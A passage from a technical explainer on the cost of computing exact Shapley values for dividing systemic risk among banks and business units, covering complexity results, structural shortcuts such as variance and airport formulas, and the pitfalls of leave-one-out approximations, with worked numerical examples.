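| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 10.5 million | 1.05 million | 12 days |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10^32 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 1.07 billion | 34 years |
| 182 | 6.6 × 10^333 | 5.6 × 10^56 | 6.1 × 10^54 | 2 × 10^47 years |

Each additional member doubles the number of risk calculations, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more members in the same time. No conceivable hardware could compute the exact value for a network of 182 countries' banking systems.

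With contagion, a single risk calculation is a large simulation. Drehmann and Tarashev used a million sets of shocks for each coalition of their 20 banks, or about 10^12 runs of the clearing procedure. The participation approach, which uses only the full network, needs a million runs. If one run took 10 microseconds, the exact calculation would take one processor 121 days, or a hundred processors a little over a day.

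An analyst can skip most of these runs. Under Drehmann and Tarashev's removal rule, whether a bank fails from the shock alone does not depend on which other banks are present. So if a set of shocks causes no bank to fail this way in the full network, it causes no loss in any coalition. The banks' default probabilities average 0.6%, so with 20 banks, at most 12% of the sets cause such a failure. Skipping the rest would cut the 121 days to about 15, though the work would still double with every bank added.

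### Running times on a laptop

Scaringi and Bianchetti (2025), in *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*, timed the exact calculation for business units whose profits and losses follow normal distributions. They measured risk with VaR and ran the calculation in Matlab on a laptop with an Intel i5 processor. Because there was no contagion, they could use the same simulation for every coalition.

| Scenarios | 10 units | 20 units | 27 units |
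|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.3 seconds | 11.9 minutes | 1.4 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 seconds | 47.3 minutes | 5.7 days |
| 10,000 | 10.4 seconds | 5.9 hours | 42.7 days |
| 100,000 | 71.9 seconds | 1.7 days | 294.3 days |

The longest times are extrapolations. Scaringi and Bianchetti timed a single risk calculation and multiplied by n × 2^n. They don't state at which entry the extrapolation begins, but the 294 days can hardly have been measured.

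The factor n × 2^n comes from doing two new risk calculations for each marginal contribution. The shorter times also fit this factor, since with 1,000 scenarios the entries for 10, 20 and 27 units all imply about 0.14 milliseconds per risk calculation. The program therefore seems to have recalculated each coalition's risk n times instead of reusing it. Elsewhere, the paper gives the number of risk calculations in a naive program as n × 2^(n−1), but that is the number of marginal contributions.

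Reusing the results would divide the times by n. With 1,000 scenarios, 20 units would take about two and a half minutes instead of 47, and 27 units about five hours instead of 5.7 days. 30 units would take less than two days. For portfolios without contagion, the exact value is therefore practical to compute for somewhat larger groups than the times in the table would allow.

One component that is slow to compute can make the exact value impractical even for a small group. Under the Basel 2.5 rules, a bank's capital charge for market risk includes a default-risk component that needs its own long simulation, and Scaringi and Bianchetti consider it computationally prohibitive to repeat this simulation for every coalition. They suggest computing exact Shapley shares for the VaR components and dividing the default-risk component in proportion to the units' standalone figures, which takes n +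 1 calculations of that component for n units. Additivity allows this separate treatment when the total charge is the sum of its components. But the shares of the default-risk component are not Shapley values, and they ignore how the units' default risks interact.

A firm can also reduce the number of members by following its organisation chart. Scaringi and Bianchetti describe a method that first divides the risk among divisions and then looks at each division's desks separately. For five divisions with six desks each, this involves 31 coalitions of divisions and 63 coalitions of desks within each division, or 346 in all, compared with 1.07 billion for 30 separate desks. The method does not account for hedges between desks in different divisions, so it suits firms where such hedges are rare.

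### One missing figure can change every share

Every coalition other than the empty one has a non-zero weight in every member's share. Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues observe in *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games* that a small change in any one coalition's figure therefore alters every member's Shapley value. If v(AC) in the chain were 5 instead of 4, the shares of A and C would each rise by 1/6 and B's would fall by 1/3.

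If a program can learn about the risk function only by computing its value for individual coalitions, it must evaluate all 2^n − 1 of them to find the exact shares. If it skips one, the values it has computed are compatible with any value for the missing coalition, and each possible value gives different shares.

Knowing some general properties of the risk function does not remove the problem. Liben-Nowell and colleagues study functions that are monotone, meaning that adding a member never lowers the risk, and supermodular, meaning that a member adds at least as much to a coalition as to any smaller coalition inside it. The chain has both properties.

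In their construction for 20 banks, coalitions of fewer than ten banks lose nothing, coalitions of s > 10 banks lose 2s − 20, and each coalition of exactly ten loses either 0 or 1. The loss function is monotone and supermodular whichever ten-bank coalitions lose 1. If all of them lose 0, every bank's share is 1. Suppose a program has checked 10,000 of the 92,378 ten-bank coalitions that include a particular bank, and all of them lose 0. If the remaining 82,378 all lose 1 and the ten-bank coalitions without the bank lose 0, the bank's share is 1.045. The losses the program has checked are the same in both cases, so it cannot determine whether the share is 1 or 1.045.

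In larger networks, the counterpart to the number of ten-bank coalitions grows faster than any fixed power of n. Liben-Nowell and colleagues use this to prove that a program that makes no random choices cannot guarantee a relative error below 1/(2n) unless the number of coalitions it evaluates also grows faster than any fixed power of n. This result holds however long the program spends processing the risk figures, so it doesn't depend on the answer to the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

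### When a short formula describes the risk

The argument about missing figures does not apply when the program has the formula behind them. A few numbers may determine the risk of every coalition, and an algorithm might work with those numbers directly. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, point out that the difficulty depends on how the risk function is given. If the input is a list of all 2^n figures, an algorithm that reads the list and combines the entries is fast relative to the length of its input. It is harder to determine whether an algorithm can be fast relative to the length of a short description.

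The exact value is easy to compute for some descriptions of the risk. For example, when all the risk comes from pairs of members, each member's share is half the sum of its pair interactions. Deng and Papadimitriou also showed that the exact value is hard to compute for the weighted majority game, even though the game is very simple to describe. Each member has a weight, and a coalition's figure is 1 if it holds more than half of the total weight and 0 otherwise. The crisis rule of Garratt, Webber and Willison has this form when the threshold is 50% of the system's assets, although they do not treat all orders of failure as equally likely.

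In a system of five banks with assets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 1, the total is 21, so a crisis requires failed banks with assets of at least 11. The smallest bank triggers a crisis only if the banks that failed before it hold exactly 10. The banks with 2 and 8 together hold that amount, as do the banks with 4 and 6. Each set has two members, so its weight is 2!2!/5!, or 1/30. The smallest bank's Shapley value is therefore 2/30.

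The calculation also works in reverse. Dividing the share of 2/30 by 1/30 shows that exactly two subsets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 sum to half their total. Deng and Papadimitriou's proof uses this step. Counting such subsets is hard for long lists of large numbers, even when all the qualifying subsets have the same size. An algorithm that computed Shapley values quickly could also count these subsets quickly, so computing the Shapley value is at least as hard.

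### Why "NP-hard" is a loose label

The class NP contains yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check, such as whether some subset of a list sums to half the total. #P, pronounced "sharp P", contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many subsets sum to half the total. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for everything in #P. An algorithm is fast in this sense if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that computing the Shapley value of a weighted majority game is #P-complete, meaning it is #P-hard and also belongs to #P once the value is multiplied by n! to make it a whole number.

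Writers often describe computing the Shapley value as NP-hard rather than #P-hard. This is correct, because anyone who can count solutions can tell whether there are any, but it understates the difficulty. Seinosuke Toda showed that fast counting would also solve a whole hierarchy of problems built on top of NP, as the theorist Lance Fortnow explains in a blog post, Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The NP-hard label also doesn't distinguish between deciding whether a member's share is above zero, which is NP-hard in weighted majority games, and computing the share exactly, which is #P-hard in those games.

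Yamazaki and Matsui (2025) show the same contrast in *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games* for a risk function that resembles a bank's losses. A coalition's risk is the sum of its members' weights minus a fixed threshold, or zero if the sum is below the threshold. Suppose a lender with equity of 11 has made loans of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 1 to five borrowers that will repay nothing. If we replace the loans to borrowers outside a coalition with safe assets, the lender's outside creditors lose the amount by which the remaining bad loans exceed 11. With all five loans, the creditors lose 10, which has to be divided among the borrowers.

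The borrower that owes 1 adds 1 to the loss if the borrowers before it owe more than 10, and nothing otherwise. Reversing an order swaps the borrowers that come before it with those that come after. If no subset of the other loans summed to exactly 10, the borrower would therefore add 1 in half of the orders, and its share would be 1/2. Here two subsets do sum to 10, which lowers the share to 7/15. The share is therefore below 1/2 exactly when such a subset exists. Yamazaki and Matsui prove that deciding whether it is below 1/2 is NP-complete, and they credit Haris Aziz with the proof that computing the exact share is #P-complete.

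These results are strong evidence against a fast exact algorithm, but they do not prove that one is impossible. Fortnow notes that nobody knows whether the functions in #P can be computed in polynomial time. #P-hardness also does not imply that the running time must grow exponentially. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slow such algorithms must be, is false. The algorithm in the proof counts the solutions of certain logical formulas in less than exponential time, although that counting problem is #P-complete. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the method does not improve on the best algorithms for finding subsets with a given sum, which still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps. The proof does not affect the argument about missing figures, because that argument concerns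 risk functions for which no formula is available.

### Close estimates of a value that is hard to compute

A share can be hard to compute exactly and still easy to estimate. In a network of 20 banks, changing the figure for one ten-bank coalition by 1 changes each member's share by about 1/1,800,000. A supervisor can ignore a change that small, although an exact computation must account for it. Yamazaki and Matsui give an efficient random-sampling method for the same function whose exact shares are #P-complete to compute. Liben-Nowell and colleagues state a similar result for all monotone supermodular functions. Their proof contained an error, and they refer readers to a 2015 thesis by Sasan Maleki for a correct proof of a version of the result.

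Both properties are necessary for a general guarantee that limits the error to a chosen percentage of each share. Liben-Nowell and colleagues prove that if a function has only one of them, no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomised one, can reliably tell whether a member's share is zero. When members hedge one another, the group's risk is not monotone. A hedging member's positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, so an error that is small relative to the total risk may be larger than the member's share.

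## Networks and risk measures that allow a cheaper exact answer

An analyst who knows something about the structure of a risk function can often compute exact Shapley values without calculating the risk of every coalition. Most shortcuts rely on additivity. They split the risk function into parts so simple that each member's share is obvious, then add up that member's shares across the parts. Grouping identical members instead lets the analyst use one risk figure for many coalitions.

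### Variance

Suppose member i's loss is $X_i$ whichever other members are present, and a coalition's risk is the variance of its members' combined loss. When i joins S, the variance rises by

$$\mathrm{Var}(X_i)+2\sum_{j\in S}\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j).$$

Any other member j comes before i in exactly half of all joining orders. On average, each covariance therefore counts once instead of twice, and

$$\phi_i=\mathrm{Var}(X_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j)=\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,\,X_1+\dots+X_n).$$

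For the insurer's death benefits, the variance of 16 and the covariance of −24 add up to the share of −8 found earlier. With 20 members, the analyst needs 210 variances and covariances instead of 1,048,575 risk figures. The proof in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* requires finite variances but no particular distribution of losses.

The formula exists because variance is a sum of many parts, each involving at most two members. The formula is a special case of a theorem Conitzer and Sandholm published in 2004. If a risk function is a sum of parts, and part t involves only $c_t$ members, the work of computing one member's share is proportional to the sum of $2^{c_t}$ over the parts.

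Standard deviation lacks this structure because of the square root. If three independent members have standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3, their variances of 1, 4 and 9 add up, so variance has no interactions. Under standard deviation, the pairs have risks of √5, √10 and √13 and the full coalition has √14, which leaves a three-way interaction of 0.74. Hagan and colleagues know of no closed formula for the shares, and *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* reports no exact polynomial-time algorithm.

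VaR and ES have the same problem as the standard deviation when losses are jointly normal, because each is then the mean loss plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. Other distributions add a further obstacle, because each coalition has its own worst cases and a member's losses therefore count in different scenarios from one coalition to the next. If the worst cases were the same for every coalition, the variance within them would again split into pairs. Galeotti and Rabitti (2024), in *Tail Variance Allocation, Shapley Value, and the Majorization Problem*, derive closed formulas for tail variance, but also give examples in which tail variance and tail standard deviation rank the members in opposite orders.

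A shortcut for standard deviation is to divide each variance share by the standard deviation of the total. Hagan and colleagues call this approximation "remarkably accurate", but in their own test of 25 assets it differs substantially from random sampling. The largest share is 24.0 by the shortcut and 18.7 by sampling. A small one is 0.8 by the shortcut and 3.7 by sampling, and the shortcut gives two others the wrong sign. Sampling error is unlikely to explain these differences, since the sampled shares sum to 184 and the shortcut's to 180.

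Dividing variance instead of standard deviation tends to exaggerate the differences between members. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* conjectured that variance shares, as fractions of the total, are always at least as unequal as standard deviation shares. Galeotti and Rabitti (2021), in *On the comparison of Shapley values for variance and standard deviation games*, proved this for any number of independent members and found counterexamples with three dependent members.

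Unlike standard deviation shares, variance shares also stay the same when other members merge. In the example with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3, the smallest member's standard deviation share rises from 0.45 to 0.57 if the other two merge, although the losses have not changed. A firm that uses standard deviation can therefore alter a desk's charge by reorganising other desks.

### Identical members

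If members fall into groups of interchangeable members, a coalition's risk depends only on how many members it has from each group. The number of kinds of coalition is the product of the group sizes, each increased by one. For five large and five small banks, with banks of the same size interchangeable, the 1,024 coalitions fall into 6 × 6 = 36 kinds, including the empty coalition. Kiang (2026), in *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players*, gives the example of the UN Security Council, whose five permanent and ten elected members form 32,767 non-empty coalitions of only 65 kinds.

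Write v(a, b) for the risk of a large banks and b small ones. The share of a small bank is

$$\phi=\sum_{a=0}^{5}\sum_{b=0}^{4}\binom5a\binom4b\frac{(a+b)!\,(9-a-b)!}{10!}\,\big[v(a,b+1)-v(a,b)\big].$$

The two binomial coefficients count the coalitions of that kind that the bank could join, and the fraction is the usual Shapley weight.

Suppose five large banks have assets of 3 each, five small banks have assets of 1 each, and a crisis occurs when the failed banks hold more than half of the total of 20. A small bank triggers the crisis only if the banks that fail before it hold exactly 10. Those banks can be two large and four small, which gives 10 coalitions with a weight of 1/840 each, or three large and one small, which gives 40 coalitions with a weight of 1/1,260 each. The small bank's share is therefore 11/252, or 0.044. Since all the shares sum to 1, each large bank's share is 0.156.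 This is a weighted majority game. Exact shares in such games are #P-hard to compute in general, but they are easy to compute here because the banks have only two distinct asset sizes.

The saving shrinks as the groups get smaller. Twenty banks in two groups of ten require 120 risk figures, but ten pairs require 59,048.

Two banks are interchangeable only if they add the same risk to every coalition of the others. Equal balance sheets are not enough, because the banks may have lent to different borrowers. *Complexity of coalition structure generation* (2011) proves that checking whether two members are interchangeable can be computationally hard, even when each coalition's value is quick to compute. In practice, the analyst has to know from the model's design that two banks are interchangeable.

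### Parts of a network that never interact

Suppose a network consists of groups G and H, and every coalition's risk is the risk of its members in G plus the risk of its members in H. By additivity, each bank's share is the sum of its shares in the two parts. Banks in H add nothing to G's part, so their share of it is zero. Deleting them from G's part also leaves the other shares unchanged, a property listed in *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries* (2025). The same holds for banks in G and H's part, so the shares can be computed separately for each group. For 20 banks in four separate groups of five, this takes 4 × 31 = 124 risk figures.

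*Attaining Fairness in Communication for Omniscience* (Ding, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2019) uses this method to divide the work of transmission among users who exchange data until everyone has all of it. In its five-user example, users 1, 4 and 5 form one part and users 2 and 3 each form their own, so the calculation needs only 9 non-empty coalitions instead of 31.

If two groups of banks don't lend to each other, their Shapley values can be computed separately only under some risk measures. Expected losses always add up across unconnected groups. Variances add up if the groups' losses are uncorrelated. ES generally does not add up, even for independent banks. The combined ES of the two independent banks described earlier was 5.68 less than the sum of their standalone figures.

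### Cost set by the largest member

An airport's runway must be long enough for the largest aircraft that uses it, and smaller aircraft can use the same runway. Littlechild and Owen showed in 1973 how to compute the Shapley value for this kind of cost. Suppose four aircraft need runways that cost 8, 11, 13 and 18. The cost for any coalition is the highest of its members' runway costs.

The runway splits into sections that cost 8, 3, 2 and 5. All four aircraft need the first section. Whichever joins first adds its cost, and each is equally likely to be first, so each pays 2. Three aircraft need the next section and pay 1 each, two need the one after that and also pay 1 each, and the largest aircraft pays for the last section alone. The shares are 2, 3, 4 and 9. With the costs in ascending order and $c_0=0$,

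$$\phi_k=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{c_j-c_{j-1}}{n-j+1}.$$

Most of the computation is sorting n numbers. The same formula divides a guarantee fund that must cover the failure of any one member. If the fund must cover the two largest failures at once, each section counts twice, except the last, which only one member needs. The shares become 4, 6, 8 and 13, which sum to 31, the two largest losses combined.

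### Counting the banks that a failure can reach

Researchers also use the Shapley value to measure how central each node of a network is. In *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality*, Michalak, Aadithya and colleagues (2014) studied five coalitional games that measure centrality this way and found exact polynomial-time formulas for four of them. In the simplest game, a coalition's value is the number of nodes that belong to it or are directly linked to a member.

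In a network of four banks, H is linked to P, Q and R, and Q and R are linked to each other. A bank is counted as soon as it or one of its neighbours joins the coalition. The bank and its neighbours are equally likely to join first, so they split the credit for it equally.

| Bank counted | Banks that can bring it into the count | Credit to each |
|---|---|---|
| H | H, P, Q, R | 1/4 |
| P | P, H | 1/2 |
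| Q | Q, H, R | 1/3 |
| R | R, H, Q | 1/3 |

H appears in every row, so its share is 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 17/12. P's share is 3/4, and Q and R have 11/12 each. The shares sum to 4. In general,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{j\in\{i\}\cup N(i)}\frac{1}{1+d_j},$$

where N(i) is the set of i's neighbours and $d_j$ is the number of j's neighbours. The program visits each link a fixed number of times, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes plus links. On a map of the power grid of the western United States, Michalak and colleagues obtained exact values about 1,600 times faster than random sampling reached a 10% error margin.

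The method extends to directed links and to nodes several steps away. It also works if we weight each bank by the size of its loss instead of counting it as 1. In the chain of A, B and C, this splits each loss equally among the banks whose failure leads to it, which gives the Shapley shares found earlier.

The match depends on the shape of the chain. In the centrality method, a coalition is a set of banks that fail first in an intact network, whereas Drehmann and Tarashev remove the banks outside the coalition. Suppose a shock hits A, which owes money to B and C, both of which owe money to D, and one failed borrower is enough to make a lender fail. Under the removal rule, D suffers a loss if A, D and at least one of B and C are present. A and D each receive 5/12 of that loss, and B and C receive 1/12 each, because either can pass on the failure when the other is absent. The centrality method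 gives each bank 1/4, because the failure of any one of them would make D fail.

A more realistic rule is that a bank fails when its losses on loans exceed its capital. Michalak and colleagues have an exact formula for networks where a node is affected once a given number of its neighbours are, but it counts only direct effects and treats all neighbours alike. When neighbours have different weights, they found no exact formula and expect the problem to be at least as hard as computing the Shapley value for weighted voting. They offer an approximation with an error of about 5% in large networks.

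### Faster methods that change the question

Under the Myerson value, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1977, members can cooperate only through links. If a coalition falls into unconnected pieces, its risk is counted as the sum of the pieces' risks, and the Shapley value is then computed as usual. An unconnected coalition therefore has no interaction of its own, and the calculation needs only the risks of connected coalitions. Twenty banks linked in a line form 210 connected coalitions. A network with a central hub saves much less computation, because 19 banks linked only to one hub form 524,307 connected coalitions with it.

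The Myerson value equals the Shapley value of the original problem only if the risks of unconnected pieces add up to their joint risk. They do in the chain, where v(AC) is the sum of v(A) and v(C). They don't when banks can affect each other without a recorded link. Suppose A and C have no loan between them but hold the same asset, and their joint failure causes fire-sale losses of 6. B adds no risk but has loans to both. The Shapley shares are 3 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C. The Myerson value assigns 2 to each bank, because it counts the joint loss of A and C only when B connects them. In an unconnected network, the Myerson shares may not sum to the total risk. The two independent banks would receive 8 each, although their joint ES is 10.32.

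The Owen value divides risk among members who belong to groups, such as countries or divisions. It averages marginal contributions only over orders in which each group's members join consecutively. For the earlier example of five divisions with six desks each, this requires 4,991 risk figures instead of 1.07 billion. Each group's total equals the Shapley value it would receive if whole groups were the members, but the shares within a group can differ from the members' ordinary Shapley values.

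The top-down method from that example takes only 346. It computes the desks' Shapley values separately within each division, so they sum to the division's standalone risk, and the firm has to scale them to match the division's share.

The table applies these methods to the chain, with A and B in one country and C in another.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 6.17 | 2.17 | 0.67 |
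| Myerson value | 6.17 | 2.17 | 0.67 |
| Owen value | 6.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Top-down, scaled | 6.29 | 1.71 | 1.00 |

The Owen and Shapley values differ because of the loss of 2 that requires all three banks. The Shapley value splits this loss equally among the banks, while the Owen value assigns half to each country, so C's share of it is 1 and A and B have 0.5 each. If the border ran between A and B instead, A's total Owen share would be 6.50. The two values are equal if every interaction either stays within a group or involves only two members. Variance has only pairwise interactions, so grouping does not change how it is divided.

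The top-down method is exact only if no interaction crosses a border. If B and C form one country, that country's share of the total risk is 2.5. All of this risk comes from the country's link to A, so the shares of B and C computed within the country are both zero, and no scaling factor can make them add up to 2.5.

Scaringi and Bianchetti describe two alternatives that keep the interactions between desks in different divisions. One adds up the desks' Shapley values to obtain each division's share. The other scales the desks' values so that they add up to the divisions' own Shapley values. Both need the desks' Shapley values first, so both still require evaluating the billion coalitions.

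### Which shortcuts survive cycles of debt

Debts form a cycle if, for example, A owes B, B owes C and C owes A. The checks below test whether a contagion model with such cycles still allows a fast exact calculation under Drehmann and Tarashev's removal rule.

1. Remove one bank and rerun the model with the same shocks. If any other bank's loss changes, the variance formula does not apply, because it requires each bank to have the same losses in every coalition. Contagion breaks this condition with or without cycles.

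2. Swap two banks in the table of debts and in the shock model. If the model is unchanged, the two are interchangeable, and the analyst can group them under any risk measure. Cycles do no harm, provided the rule for choosing among several consistent sets of payments ignores the banks' names. But in a ring of 20 equal banks, a swap changes who owes whom, so grouping is not possible. Rotating the whole ring leaves the model unchanged, which shows that the 20 shares are equal.

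3. Check whether the risk measure is expected loss. If it is, and banks affect one another only through debts, then unconnected pieces of a coalition add up and the Myerson value is the exact Shapley value. A ring of 20 unlike banks has only 381 connected coalitions. Even a heavily connected core can be manageable. Suppose five banks owe money to one another, and 15 others lend to them but borrow from no bank. Each outer bank's loss depends only on its own presence and the core's, so 511 risk figures are enough. If the outer banks also borrow from one another and from the core, this saving can disappear. Fire sales can remove it too, because falling prices affect banks that have no debts to one another.

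4. Check whether one failed borrower always brings down its lender. If so, the centrality formula can follow failures around any cycle, but it answers the question about first failures in an intact network. The airport formula also works with cycles if the fund must cover the worst single failure. The analyst runs the full network once for each bank's failure, cascades included, and divides the largest loss.

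Drehmann and Tarashev's network of 20 banks with evenly spread loans fails all four checks. Its banks differ in size and risk, each lends to all the others, a lender can survive a borrower's default, and the risk measure is expected shortfall. Computing the exact shares therefore required a simulation for every coalition.

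## Approximating from the full network with one member removed

When a network is too large for an exact calculation and has none of the structure that would make one cheap, an analyst has to approximate. The simplest method looks only at the full network and at the networks that lack one member. It uses a member's leave-one-out contribution as an estimate of its Shapley value:

$$\ell_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}),$$

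where N is the full coalition. This takes n + 1 risk calculations, one for the full network and one for each removal. For the 20 banks of Drehmann and Tarashev, that means 21 calculations instead of 1,048,575. At 10 microseconds per clearing run, the work would fall from 121 days to three and a half minutes.

Leave-one-out contributions rarely sum to the total risk, so analysts often multiply them all by the same factor:

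$$\text{rescaled share of } i=\frac{v(N)}{\sum_j \ell_j}\,\ell_i .$$

Scaringi and Bianchetti include this rescaled version in their comparison of allocation methods and call it "marginal" allocation. They warn that it ignores a member's effect on smaller coalitions and becomes unstable when the sum in the denominator is small.

Hedging can easily make the denominator small. The insurer that sells annuities and death benefits has a total variance of 68. Removing the annuities lowers the variance by 52, and removing the death benefits raises it by 32, so the contributions sum to 20 and the scaling factor is 68/20 = 3.4. The rescaled shares are about 177 and −109, while the exact shares are 76 and −8. If the correlation between the two lines were −0.725 instead of −0.6, the contributions would sum to zero and the rescaled shares would be undefined.

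### 182 countries and an epidemic threshold

Xiaobing Feng and Haibo Hu applied the shortcut to most of the world's banking systems in *Measurement and Internalization of Systemic Risk in a Global Banking Network*. Each of the network's 182 members represents the overseas banks of one country or region. The links come from Bankscope's records of bank ownership for 2009 to 2011. If a bank in one country has five branches or subsidiaries in another, the network has five links between the two countries. Feng and Hu did not base the links on loans, because public data do not identify the borrowers.

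They took their risk measure from the study of epidemics. In their model, a bank in default can infect the banks it is linked to. It recovers when a government or a buyer rescues it, and it is then immune. Defaults spread widely only if they pass along links at a rate above the epidemic threshold,

$$\lambda_c=\frac{\langle k\rangle}{\langle k^2\rangle},$$

where k is a member's number of links, ⟨k⟩ is the average of k over all members, and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square. Squaring gives extra weight to members with many links. A network with large hubs therefore has a low threshold, and even a weakly contagious default can spread through it.

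In the four-bank network used earlier to explain centrality, H is linked to P, Q and R, and Q and R are linked to each other, so H, P, Q and R have 3, 1, 2 and 2 links. The average is 2 and the average of the squares is 4.5, which gives a threshold of 0.44. Deleting H cuts P off from the others. When a deletion breaks up the network, Feng and Hu keep only the largest connected piece, which here is the pair Q and R, with a threshold of 1. The threshold is 0.5 without P and 0.67 without either Q or R, so deleting the hub, H, protects the network most.

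Feng and Hu deleted each of the 182 countries in turn and calculated the threshold of the network that remained. The table shows some of their results. The last column is an estimate that assumes a threshold of 0.043 for the full network.

| Country deleted | Threshold of the remaining network | Rise from 0.043 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.0480 | 0.0050 |
| United States | 0.0472 | 0.0042 |
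| France | 0.0463 | 0.0033 |
| Germany | 0.0445 | 0.0015 |
| Switzerland | 0.0440 | 0.0010 |
| Japan | 0.0436 | 0.0006 |
| Panama | 0.0431 | 0.0001 |

A higher threshold means a safer network. The United Kingdom comes first because defaults would spread least easily through the network without it. The order of the countries is therefore reasonable, but Feng and Hu present the middle column as each country's systemic risk, when it measures how safe the other countries would be without that country.

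A country's leave-one-out contribution is the change in the network's threshold when that country is removed. Feng and Hu plot the full network's threshold as a line in a chart but do not give its value. A value of about 0.043 is plausible, because they report that most countries lie above the line, and removing a country with few links should barely change the threshold. If the threshold is 0.043, the United Kingdom's contribution is more than three times Germany's, even though the published figures for the two countries differ by only 8%.

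The difference matters because Feng and Hu conclude that the top five countries account for most of the world's systemic risk. This may be true of the changes in the last column, but the 182 published thresholds sum to nearly 8, and the top five countries' thresholds make up about 3% of that sum. Neither column divides the full network's figure of about 0.043 among the countries.

The proposed capital charges have the same problem. Feng and Hu convert each threshold $\lambda_c$ into a charge of $\lambda_c^n/(1+\lambda_c^n)$ but don't specify the exponent $n$. With an exponent of 1, the United Kingdom's charge is 0.046 and Panama's is 0.041, although deleting Panama changes almost nothing. The network would be more fragile without the few countries below the line in the chart, yet they would pay nearly as much as Panama.

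It is also unclear which exact values the shortcut is meant to approximate. The exact calculation includes the risk of each country alone, but a single country has no links, so its threshold is 0/0. An analyst could set this risk to zero by convention, but Feng and Hu do not specify a convention. The missing standalone risk has a weight of 1/182 in each country's Shapley value, the same weight as the term that the shortcut keeps.

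Feng and Hu checked that deleting one country leaves the distribution of links almost unchanged, which supports using the same formula for the full network and for the remaining 181 countries. They did not check this for the smaller coalitions, which carry nearly all the weight in the exact value. Even the ranking adds little to a simple count of links. Ordering countries by number of links gives the same top five, in the same order except that the United States comes ahead of the United Kingdom.

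### How much of the average the shortcut keeps

The Shapley value averages a member's marginal contribution over coalitions of every size, and each size gets the same total weight, 1/n. The approximation uses only one size, the full network with one member removed. With 182 countries, it estimates the whole average from terms that carry about 0.5% of the weight.

A member's standalone risk and leave-one-out contribution may be the largest single terms in the Shapley sum, but with 182 members they carry only 1.1% of the weight between them. Each coalition size has a total weight of 1/n, split equally among the coalitions of that size. Only one coalition contains all the other members, so it gets the full 1/n. In a network of 20, this coalition of 19 has a weight of 1/20, while each of the 92,378 coalitions of ten others has a weight of about 1/1,850,000. Scaringi and Bianchetti infer from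 such weights that the standalone and leave-one-out terms are typically the largest in the sum.

The shortcut can still be accurate if a member adds about the same amount to small coalitions as to large ones. The interactions show exactly how far off it is. A leave-one-out contribution includes the whole of every interaction that the member takes part in, because removing the member destroys all of them. The Shapley value includes only the member's equal part of each. With c(T) for the interaction of the set T, the error is

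$$\ell_i-\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\Big(1-\frac1{|T|}\Big)c(T).$$

A member's standalone risk causes no error. An interaction between two members adds half its size to each member's error, and an interaction among 20 members adds 95% of its size.

In the chain of A, B and C, the leave-one-out contributions of 9, 5 and 2 sum to 16 instead of the total risk of 9, because they count the interaction of 3 between A and B twice and the three-way interaction of 2 three times. Rescaling gives 5.06, 2.81 and 1.13, compared with exact shares of 6.17, 2.17 and 0.67. This ranks the members correctly but charges A too little and B and C too much. Rescaling cuts all three contributions by the same proportion, but A's should be cut by the smallest proportion because it includes more standalone risk.

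In some networks, the leave-one-out contribution sets a limit on a member's share. If a member never adds less risk to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it, as in the chain, its share lies between its standalone risk and its leave-one-out contribution. For A, B and C, the ranges are 4 to 9, 0 to 5 and 0 to 2. If members always add less to larger coalitions, the leave-one-out contribution is the lower limit and the standalone risk is the upper one. These ranges are wide, but they are guaranteed to contain the share and take only 2n + 1 risk calculations. They are not guaranteed to contain it when some members reinforce one another and others overlap.

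### Members that can replace one another

Suppose A and B are two large dealers that do business with the same firms. The failure of either or both brings those firms down and causes a loss of 10. A third bank, C, adds a separate loss of 1. A coalition's risk is then 10 if it includes A, B or both, plus 1 if it includes C.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
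| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out, rescaled | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

Removing either A or B alone does not change the risk, because the other still causes the loss. The two banks behind most of the risk are therefore assigned none of it, and rescaling assigns the entire total to C. The rescaled shares add up to the right total, so checking the sum would not reveal the mistake. Rescaling also magnifies any error in the simulation. If noise raised A's leave-one-out contribution from 0 to 0.2, its rescaled share would rise to 1.8.

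The problem gets no better when more members overlap. *MeClear* (2026), a study of harmful entries in the memory of AI systems, proves a general version of this result. If a fixed amount of harm occurs whenever at least one of r entries is present (r ≥ 2), every leave-one-out contribution is zero, while the Shapley value assigns each entry 1/r of the harm. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of three AI agents with fully overlapping abilities, where each agent's exact share is 14/3 but its leave-one-out contribution is zero. Partly for this reason, the study leaves such teams out of its standard tests, so those tests may make leave-one-out look more reliable than it is.

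An analyst can look for overlaps by removing members in pairs as well. In the example, removing A and B together lowers the risk by 10, although removing either one alone doesn't change it. Testing every pair takes another 190 risk calculations for 20 banks and 16,471 for 182 countries. But if three dealers could each cause the loss alone, removing any two would still leave the risk unchanged.

### Averaging standalone risk and leave-one-out contributions

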